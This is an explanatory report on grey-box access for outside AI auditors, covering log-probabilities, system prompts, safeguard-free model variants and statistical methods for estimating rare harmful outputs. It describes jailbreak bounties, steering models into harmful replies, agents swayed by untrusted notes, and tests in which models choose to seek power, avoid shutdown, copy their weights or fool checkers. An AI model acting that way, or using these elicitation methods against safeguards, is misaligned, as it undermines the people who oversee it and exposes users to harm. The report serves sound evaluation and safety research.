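# Grey-box auditor access: log-probabilities, system prompts and model variants without safeguards

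## What lies between querying a model and holding its weights?

Some outside testers of AI models work for governments, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026). Others work for independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. What they can learn about a model depends in part on the access its developer gives them. At minimum, they can send messages and read replies, as any customer can. At most, they get a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Grey-box access is a common name for arrangements between these two.

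This report covers three kinds of access that lie between querying a model and holding its weights. In the first, a tester can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. In the second, a tester can read, change or remove the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message. In the third, a tester works with a safeguard-free variant, in which the developer has removed or reduced the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, the filters around the model, or both. These act on different parts of a product, which are easiest to see by following one request from the user's keyboard to the reply.

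### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a hardware chain's website which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The chain pays an AI company for access to the model behind the assistant.

The chain's software puts a system prompt before the customer's question, perhaps telling the model to answer in the chain's name, keep to household matters and decline anything about weapons. The model processes the prompt and the question as one continuous text, but customers normally can't see the prompt. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that a tester would want to see it because a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge or may be following an instruction in the system prompt.

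A safety classifier, a separate model whose only job is to flag certain kinds of text, then checks the request. Companies differ in what they do with a flag. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. Anthropic sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Safeguards can also be less visible. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

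If the classifier lets the question through, it goes to the main model, which has had refusal training on many examples of declining harmful requests. Unlike a classifier, the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so no setting turns it off. A developer who wants to test the model without it needs another version, usually a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users may see a summary of it or nothing.

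What the model computes at each step is not a word but a list of scores. Every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) receives a raw score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, "bleach", "ammonia" and "vinegar", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They are convenient because the log-probability of a whole passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

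The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the following token. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "bleach" in the example rises to about 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 51 per cent. The customer sees the chosen token but cannot tell how likely it was. An output classifier may also screen the answer as it is generated and stop it, so the customer sees only the text that gets through.

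A developer can open each of these layers to a tester, by showing what passes through it or by letting the tester alter it:

| Layer | What an ordinary user sees | What a tester could see | What a tester could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually nothing | The full text | Replace or remove it |
| Input classifier | At most a notice or a refusal | Its verdict or score on each request | Switch it off |
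| Model with refusal training | Answers and refusals, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The raw chain of thought | Use a helpful-only version instead |
| Token probabilities | Usually nothing | Logits or log-probabilities | Ask for the probability of a text the tester wrote |
| Sampling | The tokens that came up | The settings in use | Temperature and selection rule |
| Output classifier | An answer cut short, replaced or missing | The blocked text and its score | Switch it off |

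Developers can remove a model's safeguards separately, and Anthropic has done this commercially. Alongside Fable 5, it offered a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. For some biology researchers, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the pairing had continued, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 open only to vetted partners. Removing a classifier in this way does not produce a helpful-only model, because the weights are unchanged and retain any refusals learned in training.

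### Where the names for access come from

Software and security testers have long spoken of black, grey and white boxes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carried the terms over to audits of AI systems and added two of their own, "outside-the-box" access and "de facto white-box" access, the latter a variety of grey. Their definitions of the four main categories are the ones that later authors cite, adapt or quarrel with:

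- Black-box access lets auditors design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. Examples are the sampling probabilities, the input embeddings (the numbers into which a model converts text) and the activations of inner neurons (the values that the network computes on the way to its answer).
- White-box access is full access to the system. It covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in each number would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.
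- Outside-the-box access is information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues wrote that there are many shades of grey-box access, and they call a very light one "de facto white-box" access. It lets an auditor run any process on the model through the developer's own systems, but not copy the weights. The difference from white-box access is who holds the weights, since the auditor can compute much the same things either way. The darkest shades add only modestly to what an auditor can do with queries alone. In their summary of techniques, sampling probabilities make one further method possible, an attack that searches for a harmful prompt by watching how the probabilities shift. Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tuning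 all require at least de facto white-box access.

The paper mainly argues for white-box and outside-the-box access, which may be why it defines the middle of the scale so little. One of its objections to black-box testing is still directly relevant to model variants without safeguards. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. If the hardware chain's assistant declines the question about cleaning products, that tester cannot tell whether the system prompt, a classifier or the model itself caused the refusal.

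Later papers have extended or shortened the scale. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) keeps the tiers and arranges test methods by shade, with ordinary red-teaming (probing with hostile inputs) at the black end and comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning in light grey. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, with no grey tier.

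### The same access under different labels

Three schemes from 2026 try to make the vocabulary precise enough for contracts and policy, and they do not agree with one another.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for testing. Under model access, they classify log-probabilities, logits, control over the sampling method and the responses of the safety classifiers as grey-box. They classify helpful-only models, raw chains of thought and the ability to turn classifiers on and off as black-box. They count the system prompt as model information of the least sensitive grade.

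They group these elements into three Access Levels, intended to match the European Union's standards for "appropriate" access. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, but still includes helpful-only variants, classifiers that the tester can disable, the system prompt and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds log-probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses, fine-tuning on the tester's own data and fuller documentation. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, direct access to the classifiers, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. The authors consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today.

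*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, also treats sampling probabilities as grey-box access, but it includes chains of thought too. It classes helpful-only models as outside-the-box access, along with source code, logs and training data. The report is not wholly consistent on this point, because an appendix groups "low-mitigation" variants with ordinary query access and lists system prompts separately as system information. The report also defines AI Assurance Levels (AALs, not to be confused with ALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, with depth of access as only one factor. At the lowest level, the auditor has what the report calls black-box access to several model variants, along with logits, chains of thought and the ability to switch the classifiers on or off, although the report's glossary lists logits and chains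 of thought as examples of grey-box access.

The third scheme comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They were mapping what could leak or be stolen, and so they sorted access by the kind of data or equipment a tester touches. Their table has seven types:

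- queries and their outputs;
- reading the model's internals;
- writing to those internals;
- configuration;
- training and evaluation data;
- the tools and connections around the model;
- the computing infrastructure.

Within each type, they assign items to AL1, AL2 or AL3, labels they took from Charnock and colleagues. They move system prompts and raw chains of thought from AL1 to AL2 but keep input and output filters at AL1. They don't list helpful-only models, although they include "safety control modification" among the ways of writing to a model's internals.

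| Form of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities or logits | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | AL2 (grey-box) |
| System prompt | Not named in the definitions | Model information, AL1 | System information | AL2 (grey-box) |
| Helpful-only model | Not named in the definitions | Black-box, AL1 | Outside-the-box | No entry |
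| Raw chain of thought | Not named in the definitions | Black-box, AL1 | Grey-box | AL2 (grey-box) |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | White-box | Grey-box, AL2 | Outside-the-box | AL2 (grey-box) |

Much of this disagreement arises because a single scale from black to white combines how much of a system's internals a tester can see with which version of the system they are testing. Someone who sends prompts to a helpful-only model and reads the replies sees none of its internals, so Charnock and colleagues have a good case for calling this access black-box. But customers cannot obtain that model, and the developer has to prepare and provide it specially, which is a reasonable ground for not classing the access as black-box. Log-probabilities expose a little of the internals without changing the version, so a tester can have them for the public product, a helpful-only model, both or neither.

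Reading the system prompt gives the tester information, while replacing it changes the system under test. Fine-tuning changes the system most because it produces a new model, which may be why the four schemes place fine-tuning in three different tiers.

It is also unclear what counts as an output. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the interface returns the audited model's log-odds, which are closely related to log-probabilities, yet the title calls the models black-box. That label is reasonable for a model that predicts a medical outcome, because the score is the product. A chat assistant's product is text, and *Proxy Confidence* (2026) accordingly describes its black-box system as one that exposes no log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after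 an incident, defines grey-box access as what a business holds when it deploys someone else's model: serving logs, records of the tools an AI agent has used, and the system prompts in force. By that definition, the hardware chain has grey-box access to its own assistant, and a regulator who arrives after an accident typically has black-box access.

A reader of an audit report learns little from the term "grey-box" alone. It could mean log-probabilities from the public product, a look at the system prompt, or fine-tuning rights. Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the access and methods behind it, and the later schemes have made this information more important. The rest of this report covers log-probabilities, system prompts and safeguard-free variants, whichever tier a given author assigns them to.

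### What the testers are trying to find out

The value of each kind of access depends on the purpose of the test. Three purposes are common, and they call for different versions of the system.

A misuse evaluation measures how much a model could help a person who intends harm. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes one direct method, in which some people get an AI system, others get existing tools such as internet search, and evaluators compare how well the two groups do on the same task. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Cheaper versions drop the human participants and give the model questions or hacking exercises directly. Hurel and colleagues list studies with people and tests of the model alone as separate types, but both measure potential help to an attacker.

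Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do of its own accord. A tester might set a programming task with an automatic checker that is easy to fool, and count how often the model fools the checker instead of solving the problem. Nobody in this test is trying to do harm. Such behaviour also appears when testers have not planned for it, and in July 2026 UK AISI published findings on cheating by frontier models during evaluations. Anthropic ran an automated assessment of this general type on Mythos 5, looking for deception and cooperation with misuse, among other things. It found low levels and expected similar levels in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. This inference is plausible where the two versions differ only in their classifiers, which are separate from the model. It would be weaker for a helpful-only model, which has different weights because it is trained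 differently.

The third purpose is to test the safeguards themselves. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all the safeguards. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial window. Testers need the safeguards switched on for this work, as they will be for the public. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise treats the capabilities of models and the state of their safeguards separately.

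Confusing these purposes can produce a badly wrong answer. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block flagged requests, and the model made no progress. Treating that result as a measure of capability would greatly understate what the model can do, because the same model without those classifiers is Mythos 5, which the company describes as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. The result does provide some evidence about the classifiers, but only for cases where nobody is trying to evade them. UK AISI had noted in 2024 that measuring underlying capabilities might require testers to break through the safeguards first. A tester with a safeguard-free variant can skip that step and does not have to wonder whether a low score reflects the model or a failed jailbreak.

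## What can an auditor learn from token probabilities that sampled text does not show?

A sampled reply is one draw from a distribution. When an assistant declines a dangerous request, the tester learns that refusal was possible, but not whether the model would have complied on one attempt in three or one in a billion. Token probabilities supply some of that information. Testers use them mainly to score a model more precisely with the same number of questions and to estimate how often very rare behavior occurs.

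### From logits to the probability of a whole text

The formula in the previous section that turns logits into probabilities has a name, the softmax. Its logarithm is

log p(i) = z(i) / T − log Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The last term is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature. A tester who has log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary therefore knows every logit except for a constant added to all of them, which has no effect on the output.

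Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the log-probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the sum already described:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on all the text before it. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of about one in a million, although no single token was surprising. Nearly every long text is improbable in this sense. The figure becomes informative when a tester compares it for the same text after different prompts or under different models.

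### Three interfaces, and who offers them

Developers can expose these numbers in three ways, and the methods in this section do not all work with the same one.

| What the tester receives | What it is enough for |
|---|---|
| The top few alternatives for each token the model generates | Scoring multiple-choice and yes/no answers |
| The full distribution over the vocabulary at each step | Steering the sampling towards a chosen behaviour |
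| The log-probability of a text the tester supplies | Importance sampling, forecasts from a fixed harmful sentence, and comparing a model's support for one action in different contexts |

If the service allows prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with the tester's own words, the tester can score a supplied text using only the list of top alternatives for each token. The tester feeds in the text one token at a time and reads the probability of the next token from the list. This takes one request per token and fails when a token is too unlikely to make the list, which will often happen with rare behaviour.

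Ordinary customers of the largest AI companies can get little of this information in late 2026. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which explains how to call Claude from software written for OpenAI's models, lists both log-probability settings as ignored. In July 2025, Google added log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but newer models seem to lack them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, and was told it was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

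Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends on the model and on whether it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference says that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in spring 2026 received log-probabilities, but requests for several alternatives per token often caused server errors. The code posted there switches reasoning off, and one user quotes an error message that says reasoning models do not support the feature. Customers can switch off reasoning in GPT-5.6 and in Terra, a fast model in the GPT-6.1 family. OpenAI's model guidance rules this out for Sol, the GPT-6.1 model the company recommends for complex work. The vendor EvoLink lists log-probabilities among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects.

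The remaining options cover only generated tokens, so an outsider who wants to score supplied text on a leading closed model has to negotiate with its developer. Developers have reason to hesitate because log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer all three interfaces, so most of the experiments below use small open models. The main exception comes from researchers at Anthropic, who had access to their company's models.

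### Smaller error bars on short answers

Evaluators often ask a few hundred questions and report the percentage that a model gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in that percentage into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, because a different set on the same subject would have been a little easier or harder. The other comes from sampling the answers, because a model that gets a question right half the time may happen to be lucky. Let x(i) be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. A single right-or-wrong answer to that question has a variance of x(i)(1 − x(i)), and the variance of the average score over n questions is

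Var(score) = [ Var(x) + mean of x(i)(1 − x(i)) ] / n

If a model has a 0.9 probability of answering each of 100 easy questions correctly and a 0.5 probability for each of 100 hard ones, its expected score is 70 per cent. The probabilities lie 0.2 above or below their average of 0.7, so the between-question variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-question variance is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.25 for the hard ones, or 0.17 on average. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error is the square root of (0.04 + 0.17) / 200, about 3.2 percentage points. If the tester reads the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer, this removes the within-question variance and the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. The 95 per cent interval around a score of 70 then narrows from roughly 64–76 to 67–73.

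Sampling can achieve the same precision, but only with many more answers. In this example, sampling ten answers per question reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, and reducing it to 1.5 points takes 34 answers per question. Alternatively, the tester could sample one answer per question and write 1,050 questions instead of 200. Expert-written questions on dangerous biology are expensive, so token probabilities are more useful for misuse evaluations than for tests whose questions cost nothing.

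Token probabilities also help when comparing two versions of a model. If both versions answer the same questions, the tester can take the difference in their scores on each question, which largely cancels out whatever makes a question hard for both. In Miller's example, where the scores are probabilities and the correlation between the two models is 0.5, this pairing removes a further third of the variance.

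The choice of questions is still a source of error, and no access to the model can reduce it. This error is easy to underestimate when several questions concern the same passage of text, because they are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for token probabilities. A temperature of zero removes the sampling noise, because the model always gives its most likely answer. In the example above, the model would get all of the easy questions right, but its result on the hard ones would depend on whether the correct answer was slightly more or slightly less likely than the alternatives. Its score could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent, although its real average is 70.

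This assumes that the model gives its answer in its first token. A chat model may instead open with "The" or "I" and go on to explain or refuse. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "I", 0.3 to "B" and 0.1 to "A". A tester who looks only at the letters would conclude that the model favors B by three to one, when its most likely full reply is a refusal that names neither. Testers can catch this by generating complete answers to some of the questions and checking that they agree with the first token.

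Reasoning models pose a harder problem, because the answer comes after a chain of thought. Its probability is a sum over every chain r that the model might have written:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

An auditor cannot compute this sum because there are too many possible chains of thought. They can sample one chain and read the probability of the answer that follows, but by then the chain has usually settled the answer. For example, if 70 per cent of chains lead to the right answer and the model then gives 99 per cent probability to whichever answer the chain reached, reading the final probability instead of sampling the final token reduces the within-question variance only from 0.21 to 0.20. Miller therefore recommends repeated sampling wherever the answer needs a chain of thought.

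Charnock and colleagues argue, citing Miller's paper, that log-probabilities allow more accurate estimates of both capabilities and propensities. This is true for short questions answered without reasoning, which include many knowledge tests and many questions of the form "would you do A or B?". It is not true for tests in which an agent works for hours on a hacking exercise, because the outcome depends on thousands of tokens and no single probability represents success.

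### Support for an action the model did not take

By scoring supplied text, a tester can measure how strongly a model leans towards a particular action, whatever it goes on to do. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give the example of an email agent that has to send a contract to Alice. Its context contains a trusted directory entry with her address, but also an old memory and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may pick the right address and still be sensitive to the note.

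To measure this, they built 450 tasks with a known correct action and scored that action as they changed the context. The score is the sum of the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), of the action's tokens. When they inserted a statement favouring a different action and marked it as coming from a trusted source, the correct action's score fell by 2.08 on average. The same statement marked as untrusted still lowered the score by 1.10, although the models should not have relied on it. For an action one token long, a fall of 1.10 would cut its odds to a third.

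Yet switching the mark from trusted to untrusted changed the action the models produced in only 5.4 per cent of these cases. The scores reveal an influence that generated text mostly hides, and that can matter when the trusted evidence is missing. They do not show that the agent misbehaves, so a tester who reported the shift in scores as a failure rate would exaggerate the problem many times over.

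These comparisons need stable probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide. Identical requests can return slightly different probabilities, partly because computers round as they calculate, and the order of calculation, which affects the rounding, can depend on which other requests a server is handling. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, complains of errors, coarse rounding and growing variation in the probabilities. A forum post is weak evidence of how large the variation is, but a tester can measure it by repeating identical requests before interpreting a small shift. Testers also use such shifts to detect that a provider has changed its model, and some lie detectors rely on log-probabilities, as later sections explain.

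### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a model does something harmful in one reply out of 100,000, a tester who samples n replies has a (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ chance of never seeing it. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about 300,000 samples. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million. A service that handles a billion requests of the same kind would produce about 10,000 such replies.

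Models that seem safe do have rare failures of this sort. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but 74 per cent drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

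### Forecasting from attempts that failed

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a set of queries that have not produced a behaviour to predict what will happen with far more queries. For each query they define an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour. If a hundred jailbreaks fail, the sampled text shows only that they failed, but their elicitation probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude. The few queries with the highest probabilities account for most of the risk.

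For the misuse experiments, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each. In most tests, they took one sentence of harmful instruction for each substance and scored its probability after each query, which requires only one pass through the model and no sampled replies. In others, they scored only the most informative word of the sentence, given the words before it.

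To extrapolate to larger numbers of queries, they then converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes that the largest values in a big sample tend towards, then the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 60. A tester who only read the responses to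 the first 1,000 queries would have seen no sign of this.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when it used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error here, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel forecasts.

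Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment is harmful. This chance can be high even if each query carries little risk. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply exceeds 99 per cent.

The probability of one fixed sentence understates the probability of the harmful act, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. For example, two sentences can name the same pair of household chemicals in a different order and be equally useful to an attacker, but the score covers only one of them. A query that makes another phrasing more likely will therefore wrongly look safe. To test how much this mattered, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The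 extreme values again lay close to a straight line in many cases, though not all, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The extrapolation therefore seems to work with a more realistic definition of harm, but this version loses the saving in sampling because it uses hundreds of replies per query instead of log-probabilities.

To measure propensities, Jones and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 100,000 system prompts, each casting the model as an assistant in some line of work, such as sales or medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, avoid a shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and read off the probability of the misaligned choice. An auditor needs only the probabilities of the top alternatives for one token to do this. Forecasts of that probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average,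 against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases a tester would care about most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above one half. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in an open-ended situation. This is the first-token problem again, and it is worse here because the question is about the model's conduct rather than its knowledge.

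Both sets of forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the evaluation queries. Evaluation queries drawn from past traffic may meet that assumption for ordinary users, but not for attackers who learn from their failures and change their queries.

### Importance sampling

A forecast from one sentence measures the wrong event precisely, and plain sampling measures the right event at a prohibitive price. Importance sampling, a standard technique in statistics, avoids both problems if the tester can score supplied text. It collects samples from a different source, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for having done so. Write p for the model under test, q for a second model (the proposal), and h(y) for a judge's verdict, which is 1 if reply y is harmful and 0 if not. The harmful rate is

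Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · h(y)

because q cancels out. The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from q, and leads to this procedure:

1. Find a proposal that produces the behaviour often but otherwise writes much like the model under test.
2. Sample k replies from the proposal.
3. Have the judge mark which ones are harmful.
4. Score each harmful reply under both models, and compute its weight, exp(log p(y) − log q(y)).
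5. Add up the weights and divide by k, counting the harmless replies as zeros.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 replies sampled from the proposal are harmful, and each is 40,000 times less likely under the tested model. The tested model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.4 / 40,000, or 1 in 100,000, and the estimate takes a thousand samples instead of millions. It covers every wording of the harmful reply that the proposal can produce, rather than one fixed sentence. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can.

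Real weights are far less even than in this example. A weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. If the two models differ by 5 per cent on every token in the same direction, the ratio over 200 tokens is about 17,000. One reply that is rare under the proposal but much more likely under the tested model can outweigh all the others. A tester who never draws that reply will report a rate that is much too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

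Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the steered model with the original at each token, or used it only for the start of the reply. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The method worked for misuse requests and for two propensities, flattering the user's opinions and inventing facts. The gains were larger for rarer behaviours.

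They also found that innocent rewording can change a rate enormously. One request for ways to demean someone had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, and a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per request, which is enough to confirm the higher rate but gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 10,000, such as a harmful answer to the original request.

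Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, addressed that gap by constructing more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could determine independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. They trained the proposal by adjusting the model's own weights until the event became common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For the rarest events in the setting where results were easiest to check, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the training. The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, an error bound that held in 95 per cent of runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude. The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma, are tiny by current standards.

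Both methods need the weights to make the proposal model, although the reweighting needs only log-probabilities. Most grey-box testers therefore cannot use either method unless the developer prepares the proposal model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model. It samples only from the original model, pausing at intervals to shift effort towards the partial replies that look most likely to end in the rare event. A tester who could restart a model from any partial reply might be able to do the same through a developer's interface.

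Reasoning models also make importance sampling harder. Angell and colleagues show that the formula still holds if y includes the chain of thought, but they did not test it. The tester would need log-probabilities for the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, and the ratios can vary far more over a chain of several thousand tokens.

### Steering a model towards an example

Developers who want to fix a fault may care less about how often it occurs than about seeing examples of it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure does not establish its probability. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) concentrate on finding examples, using a method that does not require access to the model's weights. They start from BLOOM, an automated auditor in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and grades the tested model's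 replies from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour. They add LogitTilt, which changes how the tested model's replies are sampled.

At each step, LogitTilt runs the tested model twice. One run sees the ordinary conversation x. The other also sees a system prompt s that asks for the behaviour and a short opening phrase π that plays along with it. The method adds the two sets of log-probabilities, with a weight β on the second, and samples from the result:

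z(t) = log p(· | x, y so far) + β · log p(· | s, x, π, y so far)

Suppose the model normally begins with "Sorry" 95 per cent of the time and "Yes" 5 per cent, but under the eliciting prompt the figures are 10 and 90 per cent. With β = 1, the chance of "Yes" rises to about 32 per cent, and with β = 2 to about 81 per cent. A word that the unprompted model would almost never use stays unlikely, because a word has to be plausible in both runs. The method also removes any token whose ordinary probability is below a set floor. The tester needs the full distributions, control over the system prompt and the start of the reply, and the ability to choose each token.

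Skapars and Manino tried this on four open models of about 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, with 100 three-turn conversations for each combination. The most striking result was for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, where keeping the best of eight ordinary samples gave an average grade of 51 per cent. Letting the auditor revise its messages based on earlier attempts raised this to 66 per cent, and LogitTilt alone reached 99.5 per cent for the same computing time. WILT, which combines these revisions with LogitTilt, scored higher than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. On three behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B had looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B, but under WILT the two were equally unsafe.

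These percentages are average grades for how strongly a reply shows the behaviour, and they measure how readily a tester can draw it out. A grade of 99.5 per cent does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in nearly every conversation. In a separate comparison on single replies, ordinary sampling matched one LogitTilt sample in all six combinations tried, but it took between 11 and 898 attempts, with a median of 48.5. The grades were a poor guide to how many attempts were needed. In Qwen3.5-4B, political bias and self-harm encouragement showed similar gains from steering, of 48 and 44 points, but political bias needed 63 attempts and self-harm encouragement needed 898.

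Token by token, the steered replies were also no less probable under the unmodified model than ordinary ones. The typical token in a steered reply had a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the best ordinary samples. These figures rule out gibberish, but they are little guide to how often the model gives harmful replies, which depends on the combined probability of all such replies. Any particular long reply has a tiny probability, about 10⁻⁴³ for one of 100 tokens at 37 per cent each.

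LogitTilt suits propensity evaluations better than misuse evaluations. The grader marks a conversation down if the auditor told the model to misbehave, so high grades go to behaviour that appears without a direct request. A developer can inspect such examples and train against them. For misuse, LogitTilt could elicit information that a model normally refuses to give, but a helpful-only model provides it more directly. Steering also fails where refusal training is strong. No method raised Gemma-4-E4B above 50 per cent on self-harm, possibly because the model sometimes refused even under the eliciting prompt, which left little to steer towards.

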